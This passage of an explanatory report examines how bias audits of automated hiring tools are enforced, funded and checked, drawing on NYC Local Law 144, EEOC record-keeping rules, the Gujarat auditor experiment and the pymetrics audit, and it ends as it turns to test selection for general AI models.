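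DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to find violations of this law. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. In its answers to common questions, the agency asks them to include the tool's name and type. An applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know these details, or even that software was involved. People who did try to complain might not have reached DCWP. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

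The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, review audits more carefully and consult the technology office. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

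DCWP has since become a more active agency. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his plans for AI emphasize enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. But most of the agency's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions.

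The rules look unlikely to change soon. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules the agency plans to write between July 2026 and June 2027, does not include any on hiring software. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees but does not change Local Law 144. Under the current rules, stricter inspectors could make employers post missing dates and correct their arithmetic, but the inspectors would still have to accept the tenth employer's ratio of 0.95.

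## Record-keeping duties and access to the raw data

Readers of New York City's bias audits see only totals for each group. In a federal investigation or a lawsuit, an outsider can obtain the file behind the totals, with a row for every applicant, and redo the calculation. This works only if the employer recorded and kept the right details. Several federal rules require employers to do so, but the government is now withdrawing some of them.

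For the warehouse company, a useful file would list each person's sex, race, test date, score and result, and whether they finished the test. An analyst could then calculate the impact ratio with the 14 unfinished tests (0.80) and without them (0.89) in a few minutes. With the original answers, the analyst could also see that Cedar's log had been altered, but nothing in the file would show that Birch calculated both ratios before choosing one.

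### What employers have to keep

Title VII requires employers to keep records that bear on whether they have discriminated, and lets the EEOC set the details. Under the agency's rule, reprinted in the Federal Register (2026), a private employer must keep its hiring records for one year, and a state or local government for two. Once someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case is over. These include the application forms and test papers of everyone who sought the same job, so an analyst can compare those who failed with those who passed.

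One year of records may not be enough. In *Jones*, some of the officers needed the combined figure for eight years of drug tests. A private employer that deletes old records on schedule could leave a rejected applicant with only one year of data. This has the same effect as choosing a short period for an audit, even if nobody intended it.

The rule also fits hiring software badly, because it covers records that the employer "made or kept". Suppose a vendor scores 1,000 people on its own servers and sends the employer a shortlist of 30. The employer could argue that the other 970 scores were never its records. Even if the vendor saved them, it may have since replaced the model, and nobody could then check how the old one produced them. A rule written for software would need to cover every score, the cut-off and the version of the model.

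The general rule also doesn't require a private employer to find out its applicants' race or sex. The Uniform Guidelines do call for those records. If they are missing and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labor market, the agencies may infer that the selection process has an adverse impact. Without this provision, a company that expected a bad ratio would do best to record nothing. Suppose women are 40% of the qualified people in the area but only 15% of the warehouse company's supervisors. If the company can't produce its applicants' results by sex, an agency may infer an adverse impact and expect the company to justify its test.

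This penalty is fairly weak. The Guidelines allow the agencies to draw the inference but don't require it, and they don't extend it to workers who sue. The inference doesn't apply to a company whose workforce looks balanced, although *Teal* showed that balanced promotions can hide a harmful exam. A company can also dispute which labor market its workforce should be compared with, as Hazelwood did.

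Destroying records is riskier than never creating them. The National Law Review warns that an employer that discards records may face a claim that it destroyed evidence and may lose material it needs for its own defense.

### The yearly EEO-1 report

Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 employees, and some federal contractors with at least 50, have had to file a yearly form called the EEO-1. According to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026), the form lists the number of employees by sex, race and ethnicity in each of ten broad job categories. An employer with several sites files figures for each site.

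The form counts only employees, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it. If 30 of the warehouse company's 200 managers are women, the test may be rejecting women, or few women may apply, or many may leave. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the data have guided the EEOC's enforcement priorities and informed some investigations.

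The form has an advantage over a bias audit as a starting point for an investigation, because the employer has few choices about what to report. It can pick which pay period in the last quarter of the year to count, but it can't change the job categories, merge the racial groups or leave out a site with bad figures.

The EEO-1 also handles missing information differently from New York City's rules. At first, the EEOC told employers to record race by looking at people and discouraged them from asking. Since 2005 it has preferred that employees identify themselves, but an employer may still classify someone who declines, by observation or from employment records. Classifying people this way produces some errors but leaves few gaps, whereas several of the New York audits lacked the race or sex of more than half the applicants. The method works for people who come to work every day, but an employer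 can't use it for applicants it knows only from an online form.

The EEOC estimates that 110,000 employers spend 5.2 million hours a year on the reports, at a cost of $273 million, or about $2,500 each. The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that every site other than a headquarters takes two and a half hours, and those sites account for about 98% of the total hours. A chain with 1,000 stores would therefore need 2,500 hours even if one payroll system held all the data. At the proposal's hourly wage of $34.87 for the staff who prepare the reports, 5.2 million hours would also cost only about $183 million.

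### Data requests and discovery

When a worker files a charge, the EEOC can ask the employer for records and issue a subpoena if the employer refuses. In a lawsuit, the worker's lawyers can demand the data through *discovery*, the stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Each side's expert then analyzes the applicant file and must disclose the data and reasoning behind any opinion offered at trial, so the other side can repeat the analysis.

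Review by a second analyst is the most thorough check on an employer's figures described so far, because that analyst is paid to find mistakes. It is also slow and expensive, and it happens only after someone suspects discrimination and sues. Many cases settle, and courts often keep the data confidential, so other applicants may never learn what the experts found.

Discovery reveals less about how an employer chose its method. The National Law Review advises employers to have lawyers direct their workforce analyses so that attorney-client privilege protects them. This advice is sensible and may encourage companies to look for problems they would otherwise avoid finding. But if Birch's lawyers commissioned both calculations, the worker might never see that Birch got 0.80 before it reported 0.89. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying applicant records, so the worker's expert can still calculate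 the 0.80, even if the worker can't prove that Birch knew about it.

### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

Opposing experts can use the same records and still disagree. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, female employees accused Wal-Mart of discriminating against women in pay and promotion across about 3,400 US stores. Their statistician, Richard Drogin, analyzed the company's workforce data by region and found significant gaps between men and women. Wal-Mart's expert, Joan Haworth, analyzed hourly pay by department within individual stores and found no significant gap at about 90% of stores.

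The main choice that divided them was how much data to pool, and both results could be correct. Take a hypothetical region with 80 stores. If the stores' results are independent and carry equal weight, the gap for the whole region, in standard deviations, is:

(sum of the stores' gaps in standard deviations) ÷ √80

The table shows two very different situations that would produce the same regional figure:

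| | Small gap everywhere | Large gap in a few stores |
|---|---|---|
| True gap at each store | 0.7 standard deviations at all 80 | 7 at eight stores, none at the other 72 |
| Typical gap for the region | 6.3 standard deviations | 6.3 standard deviations |
| Stores with no significant gap | About 89% | About 86% |
| Stores where women earn less, by any amount | About 76% | About 55% |

Drogin's method would show an overwhelming disparity in both columns, and Haworth's would show none at most stores in either. The last row differs between the columns, but calculating it requires the store-level data. If Wal-Mart had published only one expert's summary, readers could not have told which column was closer to the truth.

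In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the women did not have enough in common to sue as a single class of about 1.5 million. Justice Antonin Scalia noted for the majority that a regional pay gap might come from only a small set of stores, and Drogin's regional figures could not rule this out. But Haworth's figure could not rule out a small gap at every store either. The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated.

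The experts in *Karlo* disagreed instead about which age groups to test and how to correct for testing several groups. In both cases, access to the records let each side show what the other's method could miss. Access could not settle which method was right, and a judge had to deal with the disagreement.

### Validation as a lawful answer

Under Title VII and the Guidelines, an employer with a ratio below 0.8 can still defend its test by showing that the test is valid. It therefore has less reason to look for a different way to count its applicants than if a low ratio automatically broke the law. The warehouse company's ratio is 0.67 at a cut-off of 70. The company could trim its applicant pool until the ratio improved, but a worker's expert who obtained the file could undo the trimming. If the company instead shows that people who score 70 make better supervisors than people who score 60,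 the low ratio matters much less, and the company can let the expert see everything.

Validation is often difficult, though. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r between test scores and job performance, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of supervisors it needs is approximately:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ (½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))))² + 3

If the correlation r is 0.25, which would make the test modestly useful, the company needs about 123 supervisors. But it can only observe people it hired. If they all scored in the top sixth, their scores will be close together, which lowers the correlation among them to about 0.11. The company would then need about 600 supervisors. A company with 30 has to rely on a study from elsewhere or show that the test is a fair sample of the work.

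The employer also chooses how the study measures performance, and if it uses ratings from managers who favor men, a test that favors men will look valid. A statistician can correct for the narrow range of scores, which would raise the 0.11 back to 0.25, but an analyst who exaggerates the correction can make a useless test look good.

This is why the Guidelines require so much documentation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 items that are labeled essential for reporting a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. The Office considers these requirements overbearing and notes that employers rely on long technical manuals to understand them, including one of 192 pages. They are a serious problem for a small company. But another analyst could not check the study without some of the items the Office cites as examples, including how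 the employer measured performance, the average and spread of the scores, and any statistical corrections.

### Evidence that the rules changed behavior

Researchers have little direct evidence of whether these rules made hiring fairer. Nearly all large private employers have had to file EEO-1 reports since the 1960s, so there are few similar companies to compare them with.

Some of the best evidence comes from federal contractors, which had to take affirmative action as well as keep records. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller studied workplaces as they became contractors and as they stopped being contractors. Five years after the rules first applied to a workplace, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing after the rules no longer applied, which Miller attributed partly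 to better methods of screening applicants. This suggests that regulation can change how employers hire, but the study can't separate the effect of record-keeping from that of affirmative action.

Court cases show that some employers track their selection rates by race, as Connecticut did when it made its promotions in *Teal*, but we can't tell from these cases how many employers dropped a bad test or validated a good one.

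The evidence that the rules cause harm is no better. In its proposal to end the EEO-1, the EEOC argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to correct an imbalance. Its examples include a case against Novant Health, in which an appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find that the company fired a white male executive because of his race or sex during a drive to diversify its leadership. Another is a suit against IBM, which allegedly set targets for race and sex and rewarded executives for progress toward them. Neither case shows that a government form led the company to adopt demographic goals, though they do show that employers can misuse such goals.

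### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. The order, as quoted by the Justice Department, says such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That overstates the law, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related.

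The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on June 9, 2026, and agencies have since begun to remove the rules that supported disparate-impact enforcement:

| Rule or guidance | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EEO-1 and similar reports | End them | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Race and sex in employers' lists of apprenticeship applicants | Stop requiring them | Part of the same proposal |
| Uniform Guidelines: interpretive standards, including those for validation | Rescind them | Under White House review in October 2026 |
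| Uniform Guidelines: records by race, sex and ethnicity, and of validation | Rescind the duty to keep them | On the EEOC's agenda as a separate proposal |
| References to the Guidelines in federal hiring rules | Remove them | In effect since July 31, 2026 |
| 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records | Rescind it | EEOC vote reported in October 2026 |
| General duty to keep hiring records | None of substance | Remains |

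The EEOC voted two to one for the EEO-1 proposal, with both Republicans in favor. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat, said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The reports may already have stopped in practice. The portal for filing them was expected to open in May but did not, according to the employment law firm Littler, which said it was unclear whether employers would ever have to report their 2025 data.

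The federal hiring rules have changed less than the others. NT Lakis notes that the practical effect on private employers is limited. OPM also still requires federal hiring procedures to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reported the vote on criminal records. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that screening for such records is job-related.

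The separate proposal on the Guidelines' records may matter most for anyone checking an employer's figures. If it takes effect, private employers will still have to keep application forms and test papers, but this rule will no longer require them to record each applicant's group. An analyst could then have every score and still be unable to calculate an impact ratio. Guessing race or sex from names would be a poor substitute for the missing records.

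The EEOC says it doesn't need routine reports because it can request data from a particular employer after a charge. These requests suit a specific complaint better than routine reports do, and they can cover applicants. But they depend on someone suspecting discrimination, which is hard for an applicant who has only a rejection email. The EEOC also can't obtain information that the employer never recorded.

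### Do the rules push employers toward race-based decisions?

The Office of Legal Counsel's case against the Guidelines has four main steps:

1. Almost every hiring practice has some adverse impact on some group.
2. An employer often can't tell whether its own practice does until it compares applicants by race and sex.
3. If it finds a disparity, it faces an expensive validation study and perhaps a lawsuit, and it can avoid both by hiring to balance the numbers.
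4. The Constitution forbids the government to pressure employers into racial discrimination that it could not carry out itself.

The office concludes that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination. It therefore reads Title VII narrowly. It would presume that tests are job-related, demand strong proof of causation, and require a worker to identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer would win.

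That last requirement would be very hard to meet with statistics. Suppose a worker's expert finds a model with half the disparity of the employer's model, and it identifies good supervisors 80% of the time, compared with 81% for the employer's. If the expert tested the models on 500 people, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The models may be equally accurate, but an employer could easily dispute this.

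Former EEOC officials, including Burrows and another former chair, Jenny Yang, replied on July 1. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes their statement. They argue that Title VII has never covered only intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies heavily on Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. They also object to its reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about drawing election districts by race, which they consider too different from employment to be a guide. They say the opinion offers no evidence that disparate-impact law pressures employers into race-based decisions.

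On that last point, the former officials go too far. New Haven threw out an exam because of the candidates' race, and New York State raised minority candidates' scores when it expected a lawsuit. Both are real examples of the third step, but they don't show how common the problem is. In 1991 Congress banned score adjustments and also wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute, so it evidently thought the ban and the liability could coexist. Validation also gives employers a race-neutral way to defend a test. If validation costs too much, the EEOC could simplify the requirements without presuming that nearly every test is valid.

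The former officials have a stronger case on the text and the precedents. The Office of Legal Counsel lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related, but Duke Power lost *Griggs* because it could not justify those same two requirements. The office answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, given its history of segregation. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it intended to discriminate.

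The former officials also say the opinion seems designed to let employers use AI tools without validating them. They describe disparate-impact law as one of the few legal rules that make employers examine whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. A vendor can already sell a tool before anyone has checked whether it predicts job performance, and customers would have less reason to ask whether it does if courts adopted the presumption.

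The constitutional argument against the EEO-1 is weaker than the one against liability. The EEOC argues that requiring employers to classify workers by race needs a compelling justification, and that it has none for companies nobody has accused of discrimination. It acknowledges that a federal court rejected a challenge to the census's questions about race in 2000, but says its own reports are different because their categories amount to choosing "winners and losers". But the form itself doesn't give anyone a job or a promotion.

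Its complaint about the categories is stronger. In the early 1970s, its instructions for some reports classified people of Southeast Asian origin as white, and by 1978 it counted them as Asian or Pacific Islander. Broad categories also can't reveal discrimination between, for example, Korean and Indian workers. These are good reasons to improve the categories, but ending the reports would leave even less information about the workers they now cover poorly.

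### What remains

Title VII has not changed. The statute contains both the worker's claim and the employer's defense, so both would remain if the Guidelines ended, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases. According to the National Law Review, courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles of validation, which reflect decades of research and Supreme Court decisions. An employer that threw away its validation study could therefore lack evidence it needs to defend itself.

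The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, including a pattern of it across a company. Its opinion doesn't address age discrimination claims like the one in *Karlo*. In both kinds of case, the worker's expert still needs the employer's records.

Some states and cities will continue to collect workforce data. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, says that California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York City require large employers to file reports similar to the EEO-1. Researchers could use these reports to see whether employers there behave differently once federal reporting ends. But figures like those in the EEO-1 describe employees, so a rejected applicant who wants to know a test's selection rates would still depend on what the employer recorded about the people it turned away.

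## Who picks, pays and checks the auditor

In a lawsuit, the other side pays an expert to find mistakes in an employer's figures, but most audits have no other side. If the warehouse company hires an outside auditor, it chooses the firm, supplies the applicant file, decides which jobs the audit covers, and can hire a different firm the next year.

Suppose the company asks two firms how they would treat its 14 unfinished tests. One would count them as failures and report an impact ratio of 0.80, while the other would leave them out and report 0.89. The company can hire the second firm without asking anyone to lie, and that firm may sincerely prefer its method. But if most clients choose auditors this way, lenient firms will take business from strict ones.

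*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews similar findings from other fields. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to an emissions station that fails them. Stations with more to sell to those customers pass more cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. None of these studies concerns hiring software, but its auditors have much the same incentives.

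### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to change those incentives comes from an experiment with factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant that later took part in the experiment hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the state regulator.

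An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify the firm for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided a provisional list of 633 plants near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, then used the same criteria in both groups to drop plants that didn't need an audit. That left 473 plants, 240 under the old system and 233 under a new one that ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

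1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

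Rechecking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it may sound. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants, and each plant independently has a 20% chance of a recheck, the colleges have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of visiting at least one of them.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of the sampled plants were within the legal limit for airborne dust, but the colleges found that 59% of the sampled plants were above it.

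| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors reported at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in that range when the colleges rechecked | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Readings just below a limit can be honest, because a plant may clean up only as much as the law requires. The rechecks ruled this out as the main cause of these readings. Impact ratios just above 0.8 need the same kind of check.

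The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the dust readings show that some continued. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the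 limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and the effect falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had records of violations.

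Nobody can tell which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant in the new system got the same package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison is between two years, not between randomly chosen groups. The researchers also doubt that the parts would work well alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients.

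A second team can recheck a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney, but a second analyst can reproduce a hiring audit's impact ratio only if both analysts count the same people. Rechecks would catch Cedar's altered log, but not Birch's convenient choice of method, unless there was already a rule for how to treat unfinished tests. Paying auditors for accuracy would have the same problem.

The other difference is that the dirtiest plants in Gujarat expected to be punished. New York's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so even an honest audit gives an employer less reason to change its tool.

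### The pymetrics audit

In 2020 pymetrics, a hiring-software company, paid outsiders to inspect its work. The company sold employers online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk. For each job, some of the employer's best workers (typically 50 to 100) played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like them. It then tested the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players whose race and sex it knew. The company said it never used a model with an impact ratio below 0.8 in this test.

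A team of computer scientists from Northeastern University checked that claim. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the team read the source code and internal manuals and watched an employee build a model. The team also received the files from seven completed projects, but the data for only one. The company chose most of these projects, five of them at random. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned to run.

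Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics had unusually careful payment terms. The university received $104,465 as a research grant, all of it before the auditors delivered their findings. The company had 30 days to review the report, start fixing any problems and ask for trade secrets to be removed, but it could not edit the findings. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson published the contract, the budget and an agreement not to work for a competitor.

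The auditors investigated five questions:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Did the code calculate the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Did the models use race or sex as an input? | No |
| Could an employer get a biased model through by supplying distorted data about its workers? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? | The software would not stop it, but a second employee had to review each model and a checklist of more than 100 questions |
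| Did the method of filling in missing game results hide a disparity? | Missing results were more common in some groups, but other methods gave similar impact ratios |

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but listed many things they had not examined. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations such as Black women. They did not test whether the games predict job performance, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. Wilson repeated that limitation to HR Brew (2022), a trade publication. They also didn't audit the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants, or the models it had customized for particular employers.

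Raji and colleagues criticized the arrangement because they thought pymetrics' role in framing the questions compromised the auditors' independence. They made a similar criticism of an audit that HireVue commissioned. That audit covered the documentation of a single assessment, and HireVue made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results.

Wilson and colleagues had already defended their choices. They argued that an audit needs a clear standard, and that pymetrics had a documented one they could test. They also argued that if auditors had to work for free, few people could afford to do it, and universities would be exploiting the graduate students who helped. They said pymetrics had been interested in testing groups defined by both race and sex, but that regulators did not recognize these groups, and that choosing a less accurate model to protect them could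 lead to a legal dispute.

The defense of the payment is more convincing than the defense of the scope, which is especially weak on combinations because a federal appeals court had allowed claims based on them in *Jefferies*. Scope also mattered more than money here, since an auditor paid entirely by the government would have reached the same conclusion if it had asked the same five questions.

### What the real applicants' results showed

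A later study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined what the audit had left out. It used records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers also calculated a separate ratio for each of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants. In 82 of them (10.6%), the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of positions tested. About 26% of all applications from Black people went to those 82 positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate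 as the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

These figures don't show that the Northeastern team made a mistake. The team had confirmed that the code tested each model on the bias group, but warned that it could not directly check whether that group resembled the people who would apply. Distribution shift could explain the later results. The company told the auditors that it replaced models that failed on real applicants, but they did not audit this process. Fortune (2026) reported that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the study.

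The new study has its own gaps, including missing race data for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking for it. But its central finding is hard to dismiss, because the study uses the company's own recommendations and the four-fifths rule that the company had chosen.

Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to calculate impact ratios for each position, and note that New York City's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and separate results. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covers the same games, counts an applicant as selected if the model scores them at least 50. As the law requires, this measures results rather than code.

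### Four ways to get the data

An auditor's independence matters less if the company still controls the evidence. The main arrangements differ in how much of that control they remove:

| Arrangement | What the company no longer controls | What it can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor checks the company's data | The arithmetic, and sometimes the method | Who is in the data, and what the audit covers |
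| An auditor collects the data | The records | Access to the tool, and the choice of auditor if it pays |
| Researchers send matched fictitious applicants | The applicants, the timing and the comparison | Very little, unless it detects them |
| A regulator runs the tool on a secret test set | The test population, cut-off and metric | Which version of the tool it submits |

The first arrangement is the cheapest, and it can produce results the company doesn't like if the company gives up control of the analysis, as pymetrics did for the 2026 study. But an auditor who receives only a finished file cannot tell whether someone changed it.

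An auditor could collect data independently by having the software send it a copy of every score as soon as an applicant finishes. Cedar could then no longer rewrite its log unnoticed. But permission can be hard to get. Auditors in New York have struggled to get data even from their own clients, and outsiders who collect data without a company's consent take legal risks. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements.

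Researchers can test employers without their permission by using fictitious applicants. They send pairs or sets of similar résumés with different names, then compare the replies. In the largest such study in the United States, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani and colleagues report that the study found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

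This method is excellent at finding employers who treat equally qualified people differently, but poor at finding adverse impact. If researchers had sent Duke Power matched pairs of Black and white applicants, both members of each pair would have had a diploma or both would have lacked one. Both would therefore have met or failed the diploma requirement together, and the test would have missed the disparity that decided *Griggs*. Fictitious applicants also can't play pymetrics' games, because a real person has to make the choices that the software scores.

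The method also needs many applications. Suppose an employer replies to 25% of white applicants and 23% of equally qualified Black applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, researchers would need about 7,100 applications from each group. Almost any employer would notice 14,000 fictitious applicants, so researchers usually have to combine results from many employers.

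A secret test set gives the regulator the most control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests face-recognition software through a custom interface, so companies can submit their models without revealing how they work. But a public agency can also choose the wrong comparison. Raji and colleagues note that for years NIST did not compare the software's error rates across demographic groups. It began only after outside researchers had exposed disparities in commercial systems.

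For hiring, the regulator would need to recruit thousands of people to take each vendor's test. This group would in effect be the regulator's own version of pymetrics' bias group, but the vendor could not see or adjust it. That would stop a vendor from choosing a test population that makes its results look good, but it would not prevent the failure found in 2026, so the regulator would still need to check results for real applicants.

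### Auditing like accountants

Some proposals would model AI audits on financial ones. In an *assurance audit*, the company makes a specific claim, for example that its tool has an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every job. An outside auditor then examines the evidence and gives a formal opinion on whether the claim is true. The company and the auditor both follow published criteria, so the auditor doesn't have to negotiate the method with the client.

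This would be a clear improvement on letting each auditor decide what a "pass" means. But the auditor's opinion is only as useful as the criteria behind it. If the criteria let a company drop unfinished tests, an assurance auditor could truthfully approve Birch's 0.89. The pymetrics audit was already close to this model. The team tested a documented claim against a known rule, but the claim turned out to be too narrow.

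Financial auditing is also a warning, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. A study of foreign companies listed in the United States, cited by Raji and colleagues, found better audits where the board was allowed to inspect the auditors.

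They propose a similar board for AI. It could accredit auditors, set standards, restrict the sale of other services to audit clients, and either assign auditors or pay them from a central fund. They also propose a register of audit results, so a company could not hide an unfavorable audit, as it can under Local Law 144.

The case for standards and training is strong. In one study, food inspectors judging the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomized trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. The evidence for requiring clients to change auditors regularly is mixed, because a new auditor has a fresh view but knows less about the business. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that these measures may depend on each other. Access to data, for example, may help little if the auditor isn't independent.

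### The costs of stricter audits

Applicants need privacy as well as fair treatment. To calculate impact ratios, an auditor needs each applicant's scores, race and sex, and a game or recorded interview may reveal much more. The pymetrics auditors worked with data stripped of names on a computer system that the company provided, and Northeastern University agreed to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end. These measures protect applicants, but deleting the data makes a Gujarat-style recheck harder because a second auditor can't start from the first one's files. It would be better for a regulator or another trusted body to keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period.

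Companies also have legitimate secrets. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits a section on how pymetrics trained its models, which the company asked them to remove. Readers must rely on the auditors' judgment of that part, although the team published a less detailed description elsewhere. Secrecy justifies limiting what the public sees, but not what the auditor sees. Every established audit system that Raji and colleagues reviewed gives auditors some access to confidential information. Developers of general AI models also cite secrecy when outsiders ask for access.

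Cost is a bigger obstacle for small companies. Public companies spent an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron, according to one study in the review. Audits of hiring tools can be much cheaper, particularly if a vendor's customers share the bill. The $104,465 that pymetrics paid would come to about $670 each if divided among the 156 employers in the 2026 data. But checking every position at every employer would cost more than checking one vendor's code. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system in Gujarat had benefits of $7,300 per plant and a full cost of about $1,300, including some of what plants spent to reduce pollution. They called the numbers "far from definitive", and nobody has a comparable estimate for hiring.

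An outsider also usually understands a tool less well than the people who built it. The Northeastern team spent a day learning how pymetrics worked and needed the company's help to run its code. Random assignment could make this worse if a firm that knows face recognition has to audit a personality test. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need time to learn a client's business, a regulator could assign them for longer than a year. The regulator could also draw auditors from a list of firms qualified for that kind of tool, and include someone with expertise in validating hiring tests, which the Northeastern team lacked.

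## Who chooses the tests for general AI models

A general AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, responds to whatever people type, so someone, usually the developer, has to invent the test cases.

Suppose a developer checks whether its chatbot refuses requests for help with serious crimes. The developer writes 900 requests in English and 100 in Swahili, and the chatbot refuses 891 of the English ones (99%) and 80 of the Swahili ones (80%). The overall refusal rate is 97.1%. With 500 requests in each language and the same refusal rate for each, the overall rate would have been 89.5%.

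Most of the choices in a hiring audit have a counterpart here:

| Choice in a hiring audit | Choice in an audit of a general model | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
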